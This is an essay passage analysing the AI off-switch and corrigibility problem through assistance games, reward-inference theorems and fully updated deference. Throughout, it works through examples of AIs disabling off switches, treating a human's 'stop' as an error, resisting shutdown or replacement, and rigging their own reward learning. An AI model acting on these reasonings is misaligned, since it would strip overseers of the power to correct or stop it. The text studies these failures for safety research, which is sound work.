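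Carey seems to be right about the purpose of the button. A hard-coded switch can have bugs too, and Carey agrees that some part of the system has to work. But the size of that part matters, because engineers may be able to check a few hundred lines of code exhaustively, while nobody can do that for a prior over everything people might want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research, also concludes in *New paper*, its announcement of Carey's results, that an AI that learns its utility function still needs further safeguards.

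What Carey wants is a small shutdown module, simple enough for its designers to verify rigorously. The rest of the system would have to meet three demands, even if its reward function, its prior or its list of possible actions were wrong:

1. The module can override whatever the system is doing when it detects a command to shut down.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
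3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

The hard-coded switch meets the first demand, and the detour through the garage shows why the second is necessary. The third addresses the gain of 0.01 that made the compensation scheme fail. Carey gives no design that meets all three but thinks it quite feasible to describe one within the CIRL framework, so the paper is not a rejection of assistance games.

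The games give some idea of how hard the third demand is to meet. Suppose the designer offers the cleaning robot a bonus for taking the route past the human, but no compensation for being shut down. The bonus must be at least 0.28 to be sure of outweighing the loss the faulty robot expects from mistaken shutdowns. It must also be less than 1, or the correct robot will collect the bonus and let the human shut it down when it should be cleaning with soap. A bonus of 0.5 would therefore work against this bug. But if another bug made the solvent look worth more than 100 on average, the robot could expect to lose more than 1 to mistaken shutdowns, and a bonus below 1 might not be enough.

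Compensating the robot for being shut down would remove that problem, because the bonus would only have to exceed any side benefit the robot got from avoiding the switch. But the robot would calculate that benefit with the same faulty reward function, and the bonus would add another term whose sign somebody could get wrong. Nayebi later proposed something close to the second and third demands. The proposal penalizes any first move that permanently removes future options, and it counts the switch as working only if an order to stop would lead to shutdown.

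## Inferring from behaviour how irrational a human is

A designer who does not know how often people err could spread the robot's prior over many values of β or ε and let the robot find the right one by watching people. But the robot must also infer what people want, and behaviour alone cannot separate what they want from how poorly they pursue it. Evidence may therefore not correct the robot's prior, even though it normally corrects one that gives the truth some probability.

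### A wide prior over error rates

In a single decision, only the average of Rob's beliefs about Alice's error rate ε matters, because Δ falls in a straight line as ε rises. A wide prior is therefore not neutral, since its average affects whether Rob asks Alice. If Rob considers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, the average is 50 per cent, so Rob treats Alice's choice as a coin toss. In Russell's hotel example, this lowers Δ from 8 to −5, and Rob books without asking. If Rob considers only rates up to 50 per cent, all equally likely, the average is 25 per cent, Δ is 1.5, and Rob asks.

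Watching Alice for longer need not help. Suppose she judges a long series of unrelated proposals, and Rob sees her answers but never learns how the proposals turned out:

| Share of proposals that are good for her | Alice's error rate | Share she approves |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 58% |
| 60% | 90% | 42% |
| 40% | 10% | 42% |
| 40% | 90% | 58% |

If Alice approves 42 per cent of Rob's proposals, she may be a good judge of mostly bad proposals or a terrible judge of mostly good ones. Rob can choose between these explanations only by relying on what it already believes about the proposals. If it is sure that 60 per cent are good when only 40 per cent are, it will conclude that Alice, who is in fact careful, errs nine times in ten, and more answers will make it more confident of this. It will then take each refusal as a reason to go ahead.

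The designer could rule out error rates above 50 per cent. Rob would then settle on a rate as close to 50 per cent as its prior allowed. It would no longer treat Alice's refusals as evidence in favour of acting, but it would still stop asking her.

The noisily rational human raises the same difficulty. Her probability of approving an action depends only on U/β, so Rob cannot observe any difference if U and β both change sign or are both multiplied by ten. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how travellers choose routes, makes the point about scale for rewards and noise in general. The change of scale does not affect Rob's decision here, because he defers if σ² is greater than 2β|μ|, and multiplying σ, β and μ by ten multiplies both sides by a hundred. The change of sign does affect it, because Rob would then treat her "stop" as a reason to go ahead.

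### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. They assume that the robot can already predict what she will do in every situation, which is more than any real robot could know. The robot then looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce that behaviour.

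Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour, which proves the theorem. Further observation cannot help, since the robot has already observed all of the human's behaviour. Whatever the robot then does for her, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

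Results of this kind are common, and people usually escape them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether simplicity would pick out the right pair. They measured the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair that fits:

- **Perfectly rational.** She wants exactly what she does. The reward is 1 for whatever action she takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
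- **Perfectly anti-rational.** She wants the opposite of what she does. The reward is −1 for whatever action she takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- **Indifferent.** She wants nothing. The reward is always 0, and the planner produces her behaviour regardless.

Each of these pairs of planner and reward function needs only a description of the human's behaviour and a few lines of code. No other pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function reproduces that behaviour, so the pair is itself a description of it.

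The right pair is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and label it a conjecture. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right pair can be written very briefly.

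The correct pair of planner and reward function can be reversed whether or not the conjecture holds. Putting a minus sign in front of the true reward function and another inside the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. The problem remains even if the program's running time is counted as well as its length.

### What one press could mean

Suppose Rob proposes the expensive hotel and Alice presses the switch. The three absurd accounts of her, and a sensible one, give the press different meanings:

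| Account of Alice | What the press means | What Rob would do |
|---|---|---|
| She always does what is best for her | The booking is bad | Stop |
| She always does what is worst for her | The booking is good | Book |
| She wants nothing | Nothing | Either |
| She usually does what is best for her, with some known mistakes | The booking is probably bad | Depends on the prior and on her mistakes |

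Rob could watch every press Alice ever makes and still be unable to rule out any row. A robot that gave the first two rows equal weight and began with no view about the booking would learn nothing from a press.

A designer who cares only about deference might accept the first row, which amounts to fixing ε at 0. Rob would then stop whenever Alice pressed the switch, but it would also draw false conclusions from her mistakes.

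### Circular preferences

A robot can also go wrong when no reward function describes the person. In 2016, researchers discussing assistance games gave the example of Alice, whose preferences are circular. She chooses the beach over the city, the city over a mountain hut, and the hut over the beach. Offered all three, she picks the beach one time in six, the city two times in six and the hut three times in six.

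Rob believes that the beach is worth 0 to her. It gives equal probability to the city being worth 10 and the hut 5, and to the reverse. Showing her all three options lowers the payoff by 1. Rob treats her choice as the best move for her true utility, as in an assistance game, even if Rob could have predicted it.

1. If Rob offers the city and the hut, it expects her to pick the better one, worth 10.
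2. Offering all three is worth 9, and a pair that includes the beach is worth 7.5 on average, so Rob offers the city and the hut.
3. She picks the city, and Rob concludes that the city is worth 10 and the hut 5.

If Rob had offered all three, she would most often have picked the hut, which would have supported the opposite conclusion. If it had offered the beach and the city, she would have picked the beach, which both of its hypotheses rule out. Rob has no reason to ask the question that would reveal its mistake.

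Rob's certainty about a question with no settled answer puts the off switch at risk. If Alice later tries to stop Rob from booking the city, it will defer only if it thinks she never errs. Raising β would make Rob slower to reach certainty, but no value of β describes Alice correctly. A noisily rational person picks the better of two options more than half the time, so that person's usual choices cannot form a cycle the way Alice's do.

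### How much damage a small error does

Designers do not choose their human models at random, so it matters how badly a robot can go wrong with a model that is nearly correct. Hong and colleagues found both discouraging and encouraging results on this question.

A discouraging theorem applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions. For any set of observations and any model of the person, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the one the robot infers. The squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by distorting her behaviour at precisely the actions the robot observed, which the researchers think is unlikely to occur naturally.

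Encouragingly, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, if people respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better should never make her switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, but many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

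The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot had to infer the pad's position from their play. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers changed its model of the player from near-perfect to more like the real players. This is good evidence that better models of people help when the unknown reward is a single number and everyone agrees on the aim of the game.

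Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the way Hong and colleagues measured error in inverse reinforcement learning, which is the inference of rewards from behaviour. By that measure, a reward of 0.01 for an action is very close to a reward of −0.01, although the first makes the action worth taking and the second makes it worth avoiding. Skalse and Abate instead compared how reward functions rank possible plans. They proved that a model of a human in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward cannot guarantee a roughly correct ranking if the model is even slightly wrong.

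The off-switch game shows how this can happen. A noisily rational human approves the action 50.25 per cent of the time if U is 0.01β and 49.75 per cent of the time if U is −0.01β. A robot that misjudges her rate of accidental presses by half a percentage point could therefore get the sign of U wrong. This matters little if β is 1, because the action is then worth only 0.01 or −0.01, but if β is 1,000, the action is worth 10 or −10.

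Small errors about how people weigh the future can also change the ranking. Suppose Alice is indifferent between a benefit of 100 today and some benefit in fifty years. If she discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, the later benefit is worth about 164 when it arrives. A robot that assumes 2 per cent will infer a value of about 269, so it will give up another benefit worth 200 in the same year to secure it. Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate, or in the robot's model of how actions lead to outcomes, can lead it to infer a reward function nearly unrelated to the true one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this for a wide class of models of human behaviour.

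These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that they are typical. But they rule out a general guarantee that a slightly wrong model of the human leads to only slightly wrong conclusions.

An error in β is an exception. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a robot using the noisily rational model learns the correct ranking of plans even if its β is wrong, as long as everything else in the model is right. This agrees with what Milli and colleagues found in their game of repeated orders. But the proof assumes unlimited data. A robot interpreting a single press has very little, so β affects how strongly the press counts against its plan.

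Robots can also be wrong about what the person was able to do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys the product in the flashy packaging because she could not properly assess the cheaper one. A robot that thinks she compared both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about her options updates towards the opposite of her true reward. A robot can easily make this error with an off switch. If it thinks Alice could have pressed the switch, it will take the fact that she didn't as approval, even if she was asleep or did not know where the switch was.

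### Learning rewards and errors together

Researchers do estimate rewards and irrationality from the same data, sometimes with useful results. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods of economists and computer scientists and concludes that both fields face the same problem, which is that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Both fields deal with it by making further assumptions, for example that people's beliefs about the odds are correct. The survey also describes a model that Google researchers fitted to 110 million trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Assuming that drivers aren't trying to arrive late does no harm, because nobody seriously suspects that they are.

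Similar assumptions appear in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models on people's comparisons of their answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, a common approach gives each rater her own rationality parameter but keeps it fixed across contexts. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies the parameter so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less, though somebody still has to decide what counts as a bias.

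*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward and a rationality parameter that varies with context. It assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the rationality parameter is one known function plus a weighted sum of others. Because the known function has a fixed weight, multiplying the whole parameter by ten or reversing its sign would violate the assumptions, unless a weighted sum of the other functions can reproduce the known one.

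The most detailed attempt to separate preferences from mistakes studied language models rather than people. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) describes an experiment in which models played three games where their own payoff could conflict with other players' payoffs or with the environment. The researchers used the models' choices to estimate each model's preferences together with several kinds of imperfection, such as short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat itself, and occasional lapses unrelated to the stakes. These joint estimates predicted new choices better than estimates that assumed perfect planning, and they kept some predictive value when applied to a different game.

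Good predictions do not show that the split between preferences and mistakes is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd pairs predict behaviour perfectly. But Abels and colleagues could also compare the inferred preferences with the 24 different sets of priorities they had instructed the models to adopt, and the two broadly matched. A robot watching Alice has no such list to check against.

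### When the robot knows exactly how she errs

One view in the comments on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* is that irrationality is mostly harmless once the robot knows the exact form it takes. There is good evidence for this as a claim about learning. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that some biases made their rewards harder to infer and others made them easier. Wrongly assuming that the person was noisily rational harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did.

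One simulated person looks only a few steps ahead, so she heads for a small reward nearby because she cannot see a larger one further off. A robot that knows this learns little about the distant reward from her choice, but one that thinks she is noisily rational concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better.

The claim does not carry over to deference. Even if Rob knows that Alice errs exactly 40 per cent of the time, it will not ask her about the hotel, because it stops asking when her error rate reaches 31 per cent. Measuring ε correctly would let a designer predict when Rob will bypass Alice, but would not prevent it. Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that a robot that best served people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human".

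### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is making a mistake. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose giving a robot a minimal set of them.

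For the off-switch game, the most basic assumption is that people press the switch for good reasons more often than for bad ones. This keeps ε below 50 per cent and β above 0, and rules out the anti-rational reading of a press. It does not determine how far below 50 per cent ε lies, and whether Rob asks depends on that.

A designer could estimate ε from cases where she already knows what people want, such as a drill in which the robot proposes something everyone agrees is harmful. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses this approach to learn how behaviour relates to rewards. But such cases tend to be easy, so the estimate would probably be too low for complicated plans.

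Better cognitive science could help, but only by revealing how people reach their decisions. More accurate predictions of behaviour would not be enough, because the robot in the theorem already predicts behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls with a very strong hand against a confident opponent. Her call is consistent with two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he will win.

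If she were a computer program, reading the code could settle the matter. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below a half. This works only if the reader knows what each quantity in the program stands for, and nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which participants gave different answers about which gamble it was rational to choose, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who sets ε is therefore partly deciding which of Alice's refusals to treat as errors.

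### Keeping several human models in play

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* suggests that a robot could remain uncertain about which human model is right. By itself, this changes little in a single decision. Suppose Rob gives a 90 per cent probability to Alice erring 1 per cent of the time and a 10 per cent probability to her erring half the time. Her average error rate is then 5.9 per cent. In Neth's version of the hotel example, Rob tolerates only 1.2 per cent, so it books without asking, even though it thinks Alice is very probably reliable enough.

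A more cautious rule would let Rob bypass Alice only if doing so is better under every model it takes seriously. Under the 1 per cent model, asking is better by 0.09, so Rob would ask. If Alice's answers turned out to be no better than a coin toss, asking would be worth 20 on average, compared with 40 for booking outright. The designer would no longer have to find the correct ε, but she would have to make sure that the set included at least one model in which Alice is reliable enough to be worth asking, and that Rob never discarded that model after misreading a run of her answers.

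## A robot that can learn what humans want without obeying them

In the off-switch game, Rob can find out what Alice wants only by giving her the chance to stop it. A real robot could also learn this by reading her old reviews, watching which hotels she books for herself, or asking her sister. It might then have reason to keep learning about her but not to obey her.

In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their model, which is that the person at the switch is "the *only* source of information about the objective". If the robot had another source, they write, it might "disable its off switch, learn that information, and then decide". The robot's deference therefore depends on what Clark calls "the information architecture".

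Russell's version of the hotel example shows how strong the incentive to disable the switch can be. In it, G is 18 and L is 8. If Alice errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 18 − 0.1 × 26 = 15.4 and booking at once is worth 10, so Rob defers under the original rules. Now suppose Rob can also investigate until it knows exactly what the hotel is worth to her. A working switch can then only do harm, since Alice might press it by mistake. Disabling the switch, investigating and then deciding is worth 18 minus the cost of the investigation, which is better than deferring if the investigation costs less than 2.6.

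In general, learning first is better if the utility lost by doing so is less than ε × (G + L). G + L is the average absolute value of U, so it increases when Rob's beliefs are spread more widely around the same mean. The wider spread gives Rob a stronger reason to defer rather than act at once, but also a stronger reason to get its information elsewhere.

Rob's other source only has to be more reliable than one answer from Alice, so it could even be Alice herself, asked more than once. If her mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time, and following the majority is worth 17.3. Rob would rather disable the switch and count her first "no" as one vote out of three than obey it, as long as asking two more questions reduces that value by less than about 1.9. A more reliable source is impossible only if Alice never makes mistakes.

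### The updated deference problem

The general form of this objection comes from Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and co-wrote *Corrigibility*. He considers designers who make an AI uncertain about its goal and then tell it to accept shutdown because they know something about that goal that it doesn't. He argues that an AI that believes them would do better to learn what they know by observing them, and that it would then have no further reason to defer.

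In Yudkowsky's example, an AI considers three utility functions equally likely, and no single outcome does well on all three. The AI believes that people know which function is right and would satisfy it fairly well if left to themselves. Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a concrete version, in which humans may want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the switch. The AI concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and now considers the other two equally likely.

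Neither version has numbers, so suppose the AI can achieve a value of 100 if it makes the right thing and 0 if it makes the wrong one, and that humans would achieve 60 by themselves after a shutdown. Getting an accurate answer to a yes-or-no question reduces the value achieved by 1.

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Go on making blue paperclips | 0 |
| Switch to red paperclips | 50 |
| Switch to yellow staples | 50 |
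| Make half of each | 50 |
| Shut down and leave the rest to humans | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which is right, then make it | 99 |

Shutting down is the best of the first five options, which is the argument for using uncertainty. The sixth option is Yudkowsky's objection.

Making the AI more uncertain makes guessing worse than shutting down, but it hardly affects how learning first compares with shutting down. If a thousand functions are equally likely, a guess is worth only 0.1, so shutting down is better if humans would achieve almost anything on their own. But if each question halves the list, ten questions are enough to find the right function, and learning first is still worth 90. The list would need about a trillion functions before shutting down became better than learning first.

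An AI that can foresee learning its goal later also has a reason to avoid shutdown now, while it is still very uncertain about that goal. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI will behave as if it already had the utility function it would reach after seeing all the evidence it can get. If that function differs from what people want, the AI will resist shutdown, much as it would with any other wrong goal, and will resist attempts to change its learning rule.

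### How evidence uses up the prior

The updated deference problem matters for tuning because σ is only a starting value. Suppose each piece of evidence is an estimate of U with a random error of standard deviation τ. After n pieces of evidence, the variance of the robot's beliefs is

σₙ² = 1 / (1/σ² + n/τ²)

This is always less than τ²/n, however large the initial σ. Since a robot defers to a noisily rational human only if its variance exceeds 2β|μ|, it must stop deferring by the time n reaches τ²/(2β|μ|). The designer can make it stop sooner by choosing a smaller σ, but no choice of σ can delay it beyond that point.

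For example, let β be 1 and τ be 5, and suppose the evidence keeps the robot's estimate of U at 1:

| Starting σ | Pieces of evidence after which the robot still defers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Up to 6 |
| 10 | Up to 12 |
| 1,000 | Up to 12 |

The designer could instead make the robot believe that its evidence is noisier than it is. Doubling τ quadruples the limit, but the robot also learns more slowly.

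If the human never errs, Δ stays above zero for as long as any uncertainty remains, but it shrinks quickly. With a starting σ of 2, Δ falls from 0.40 to 0.15 after ten pieces of evidence and to about 0.003 after a hundred. By then the robot would bypass anyone with a fixed error rate above about a third of one per cent, whereas at the start the threshold was 22 per cent.

In the game of repeated orders that Milli and colleagues studied, a robot with the right model ends up following only the best orders. If its owner gives the wrong order one time in ten, the robot will eventually disobey exactly those orders.

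### Whether the robot would be right to refuse

That result suggests a reply to Yudkowsky. Suppose the true human utility function is one of the three in his example. The AI expects to achieve a utility of 99 by staying on, while humans would achieve 60 without it. If the AI is right, shutting it down would be a mistake by the humans' own standards. If it is wrong, it has made a factual error, and a more capable AI should make fewer such errors. On this view, the only difficulties are that the prior may rule out the truth and that competition may reward developers more for AIs that act effectively than for AIs with accurate beliefs.

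One of the advisers on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* partly agrees, writing that it is perhaps acceptable for an AI to stop deferring to you if it has learned your preferences perfectly. Such an AI would also have good reason to learn them thoroughly. With a billion years ahead of it, it would gain by spending a thousand on a single question if the answer had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling what it could achieve.

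An AI can be right about every fact and still have the wrong goal, which is a problem for this reply. *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, a short forum post, divides the task into an easy step and a hard one. The easy step is learning what people want, which even a hostile AI would do in order to fool them. The hard step is giving the AI a rule that picks out what people want from everything else it knows about them. For example, Alexander frowned and occasionally cursed the keyboard as he rewrote his essay several times. If an AI's rule counted whatever he did as what he wanted, it would conclude that he enjoyed this, however many facts it had about him.

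Alexander's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell. Russell objected that the AI in the example is certain of a very bad utility function, which could happen only if its prior gave every alternative a probability of zero. Yudkowsky answered that the AI does not need to be certain. It stops learning when more evidence would help too little to justify gathering it, and then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He worries that this average will be far from human values for any learning rule people now know how to state.

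Russell also considered a prior that is only slightly wrong, so that the AI secures 99.9 per cent of what humans could have had. He thought humans would probably still be much better off than they would be through their own efforts. Alexander writes that even an AI whose goal is 0.1 per cent wrong would resist shutdown. Both can be right, because Russell is describing how well people fare and Alexander whether the switch works. But Russell assumes the 99.9 per cent outcome, and Skalse and Abate showed that a nearly correct reward function can still rank plans very badly.

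Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much it helps to have an AI learn human values instead of having people write them down. Alexander had suggested that this only replaces the problem of specifying values with the problem of specifying how to learn them. Russell compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is far better than guessing the answer. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he said that an AI with a perfect rule would not need an off switch, while an AI with a flawed rule would not let anyone use the switch or fix the flaw.

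Alexander declined to judge between them but thought they mainly disagreed about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct, and that seems right. People lose little when the robot stops deferring if its prior and learning rule lead it to the truth in the limit. But if they lead it to a wrong model, uncertainty won't make it accept correction. Uncertainty therefore gives no lasting protection to researchers who wanted an off switch because they didn't trust themselves to get the learning rule right.

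Designers may gain some time. The limit could be far off, and until then the robot may have more to learn from people than from anything else. Designers could also let it learn from recorded data first and inspect its conclusions before giving it any power. More hopefully, the science of human decision-making may improve as fast as AI does, so that each new system starts with a good enough learning rule. This would help only if people could still replace the old systems, which would have a reason to resist replacement.

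### When staying on is itself a risk

Russell also answered that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action. Humans might object to it, for example if the robot is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. A robot that isn't sure humans would let it wait has a reason to leave the switch working while it waits. Russell questioned whether there is any problem if waiting is guaranteed to be harmless.

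An order to shut down can be evidence that staying on is dangerous. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, distinguishes what an agent prefers before someone asks it to stop from what it prefers afterward. His dog would rather eat what it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that generally expects to do more good by staying on might take a shutdown order as a sign that a rare catastrophe has become more likely.

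In the paperclip example, suppose the AI concludes from the order that just staying on might cause a disaster with a utility of −1,000. Learning first was worth 99 and shutting down was worth 60, so the AI will shut down if it puts the chance of disaster above about 3.5 per cent. A designer could try to build this into the prior by including possible worlds where the AI is dangerous even while it only watches, and where people can tell that it is.

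Yudkowsky replies to this kind of proposal that the AI will take the order into account like any other evidence. After that, it has no obvious reason to expect its own reasoning to go wrong, since an agent normally considers it a good idea to act on its updated beliefs. He thinks designers need an AI that believes it will reach the wrong answer however it tries to correct itself, unless it shuts down. He compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that whether you stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, you will have chosen the city where you die. Yudkowsky suggests the comparison as a direction for research and doesn't offer a design.

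Thorstad argues that anyone who expects an AI to ignore such a warning must show that it would badly misunderstand human preferences, or care little about them, even when people state them emphatically. That is a fair demand, and his argument gives some reason to expect an AI with a roughly accurate prior to heed the warning in an emergency. It doesn't apply if the AI treats the order as a mistake, as Carey's faulty cleaning robot did.

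### A prior that never becomes certain

If evidence removes uncertainty, a designer might look for uncertainty that no evidence can remove. The Arbital article considers an AI that believes it cannot find out which utility function is right, and shows that such an AI has no reason to defer to people. Deferring makes sense to the AI only if it thinks that people's behaviour depends on the right function, and in that case it can learn the function by watching them. If their behaviour doesn't depend on the right function, the AI gains nothing by deferring and acts on the average of the possible functions.

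A more promising idea is to have the robot expect people to change, so that it never becomes certain what they want. Suppose it believes that U shifts each day by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and it receives one piece of evidence a day, again with τ = 5. Its variance then settles at about 4.5 instead of falling towards zero. If β is 1, the robot will keep deferring indefinitely as long as its estimate of U stays below about 2.3.

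If Alice's tastes change this fast, the belief is accurate and the designer loses nothing. If her tastes are fixed, the robot keeps discounting old evidence that is still good, so its estimate of U keeps varying around the true value with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Exaggerating how fast her tastes change also doesn't ensure that the robot defers to her. If U is 1, the estimate will be above 2.3 about one day in five, and on those days the robot will bypass her.

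New plans also make the robot uncertain again, because it can't infer much from Alice's taste in hotels about whether she would accept an orange sky. But in both cases the robot has a reason to stay on and find out. This uncertainty can make it ask before it acts, but it can also make it less willing to accept a shutdown that would end its chance to learn.

### Influence over what it learns

So far the robot has been trying to discover what people want. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that can also influence what they learn about those wants. In one example, a child will take up whichever career the parent it asks recommends. It gets a reward of 10 as a banker or 1 as a doctor, depending on which career it has learned to value. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by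 choosing whom to ask. It will ask the mother even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 whichever career is right, because it would still get 9, compared with 1 from asking the father.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. In a simulation, they placed an agent on a small grid with money and a stethoscope each one step away, in different directions. The father was one step from the start and the mother two, and each step carried a penalty of 0.1. They treated the mother's answer as correct. They then compared this agent with a second one whose goal was whatever the mother would say, even if it never asked her.

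| What the parents would say | What the first agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its true reward | True reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

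In the first row, the agent goes to hear an answer it already knows, because the goal counts only once it has heard the answer. In the second row, it avoids a question because it knows it won't like the answer. The process in the third row is not riggable, since neither parent is more likely to say "banker", but the agent still does badly by choosing the more convenient parent.

An agent can even reverse its goal without changing the probability of each goal. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that is assigned a colour by coin toss and is normally rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. It is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, but it makes the switch because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

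"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. An assistance game meets this condition in theory, because Alice's utility function is fixed before Rob does anything, but a real system might not. If Rob were programmed to treat her approval as what makes a booking good, rather than as evidence that it is good, he would gain by asking her when she was tired or easily flattered.

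Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal in terms of what would have happened without the agent. If people tell an AI to maximise whatever reward they write down and put in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the message itself. If they instead tell it to maximise the reward they would have written had they never turned it on, forging the message achieves nothing, because a forged message is no evidence of what they would have written.

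The drawback is that designers must specify the learning rule rigorously in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. If a designer keeps the power to rewrite Rob's learning rule, Rob therefore has a reason to influence how she rewrites it. But giving up that power would leave her unable to fix mistakes in the rule.

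## Private information, repeated tasks and costly questions

A robot with an accurate prior can still have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. The original off-switch game rules this out only by assuming that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, that there is only one decision, and that asking the human carries no penalty. Researchers have since dropped each of these assumptions.

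### A robot with private information

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) have the human and the robot observe different things before each chooses. The other rules stay the same. The human is rational, but her answers can only be as good as her information.

In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The robot has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. Only the robot knows which kind it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

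| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human has to decide from the version alone. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff is then 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.75, which is the best they can do without talking to each other.

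If the robot has legacy code, running it immediately is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1. If the robot asks first, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the code would have worked, and approves on version 2.0, where it fails. Asking is therefore worth −0.5, and Δ is −1.5. Expressed as the fixed error rate, ε is 100 per cent for legacy code and 0 for modern code, although the human reasons perfectly in both cases.

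Changing the robot's prior over versions cannot make it ask about legacy code. Asking has an expected value of −1 times the probability of version 2.0, so it is worse than switching off unless that probability is 0. The robot runs the code if it puts the probability of version 1.0 above a quarter, and switches itself off if it puts it below a quarter. To make it ask, a designer would have to make it falsely believe that legacy code does harm on 1.0 and works on 2.0.

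A message in either direction solves the problem. If the robot can tell the human which code it has, she knows everything relevant, so the robot can always defer and the average payoff rises to 2. The payoff is also 2 if she tells the robot her version and it decides alone.

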